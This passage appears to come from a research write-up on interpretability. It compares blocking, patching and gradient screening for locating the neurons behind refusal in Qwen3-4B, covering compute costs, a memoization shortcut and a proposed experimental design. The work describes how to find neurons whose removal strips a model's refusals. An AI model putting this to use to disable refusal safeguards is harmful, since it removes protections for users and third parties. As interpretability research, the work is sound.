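Blocking saves no computation over exact patching, because both need an altered run for each neuron and prompt. Assuming a computer could process 1,000 short prompts a second, 35 million passes would take about ten hours and 175 million about two days. That is practical for a score based on the first token. Generating 200-token answers would take about seven billion steps for the smallest of these experiments, and someone would still have to judge 35 million answers.

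The practical solution is to screen all the neurons with a gradient and then test a few exactly. Testing the top 1,000 and another 1,000 drawn at random from the rest, on 100 prompts, takes 200,000 passes, about 175 times fewer than testing them all. The random sample gives a rough estimate of how many important neurons the screen missed. If none of those 1,000 has a large effect, up to 0.3% of the rest could still be important at 95% confidence, which is about 1,000 neurons, as many as the screen selected.

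Reusing computation also saves time. A mutant is identical to the original network up to the first layer that the mutation changes. Mure, the tool in *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, therefore runs the original once, stores the values at that point, and runs only the remaining layers of each mutant. On seven networks, this saved between 16% and 76% of the time, with an average of 45%, without changing the mutation score. Two approximate methods saved 64% and 89%, but their scores were wrong by 3% and 5% on average, and by 13% and 19% at worst.

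The experiments covered image and text classifiers but no transformers, and ran only on ordinary processors. The paper warns that rounding on graphics processors could make the results drift. The saving also shrinks when each mutant changes more neurons, because the first change tends to come earlier in the network.

This shortcut suits mutants with one altered neuron. Qwen3-4B has the same number of feed-forward neurons in each of its 36 layers, so a mutant can skip an average of 17.5 layers before the altered neuron, or 49% of the stack. That would reduce the computation for 35 million passes to the equivalent of about 18 million. Patching can use the same shortcut, so the saving doesn't favour either method. The shortcut stops working once a mutant writes a different word from the original, because the stored values then belong to a different text.

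### A fair comparison

A test of mutation operators against patching should begin with known circuits, where a wrong ranking is easy to recognise. A method that can't beat a random ranking on a dozen components is unlikely to succeed with 350,208. Each method would rank the same heads and layers. InterpBench's ground truth suits patching, so the compiled networks would be a better test for operators that set something to zero. The program shows which constant signals the network needs. A network with a deliberately added backup would also be worth building.

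For refusal, all the methods should have the same compute budget and rank the same candidates, say 2,000 neurons, half from a gradient screen and half drawn at random from every layer. Blocking each candidate on both prompts in each of 100 pairs takes 400,000 altered runs, and so does patching it in both directions. Fuzzing with five draws would cover only 20 pairs in the same number of runs. The gradient method could use the compute it saves to check its highest-ranked neurons exactly.

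The size of the edits is harder to equalise. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the harmful prompt and 4.9 on the harmless one, blocking changes it by 5 and patching by 0.1. But both methods change a neuron's output along the same outgoing weights, so making the edits equal in size for every neuron, at the same tokens, would make them identical apart from their sign, leaving little to compare. It is better to scale the methods so that their average change to the residual stream, across all the candidates, is the same. The researchers should report the unscaled results too.

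The researchers would then use each method to pick its top 50 neurons and test every list on new prompts about new topics. A list may look best under the kind of edit that produced it, so they should test each one with both blocking and patching. The controls would be at least 99 random sets of neurons from the same layers with outputs of similar size, and shuffled versions of the chosen neurons' edits. The researchers would record the refusal gap on all the prompts. On a smaller sample, judges who don't know which list they are grading would read the full answers and sort them into refusals, help and neither.

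Harmless prompts need equal attention. Some should share a topic with the harmful ones, and others should have answers that a program can check. A list that removes more refusals but also spoils more harmless answers isn't clearly better. The "safety regions" that Li and colleagues compared changed with the prompts, so the whole ranking should be repeated with several prompt sets.

The researchers should set the criterion for success in advance. Mutation operators would be worth using if their list of neurons outperformed the list from gradient screening and patching on new prompts, by more than the results vary between prompt sets, and with no more damage to harmless answers. If each list did better only when tested with the kind of edit used to find it, that would probably be because blocking finds neurons with high activity, while patching finds neurons whose activity differs between the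 prompts.
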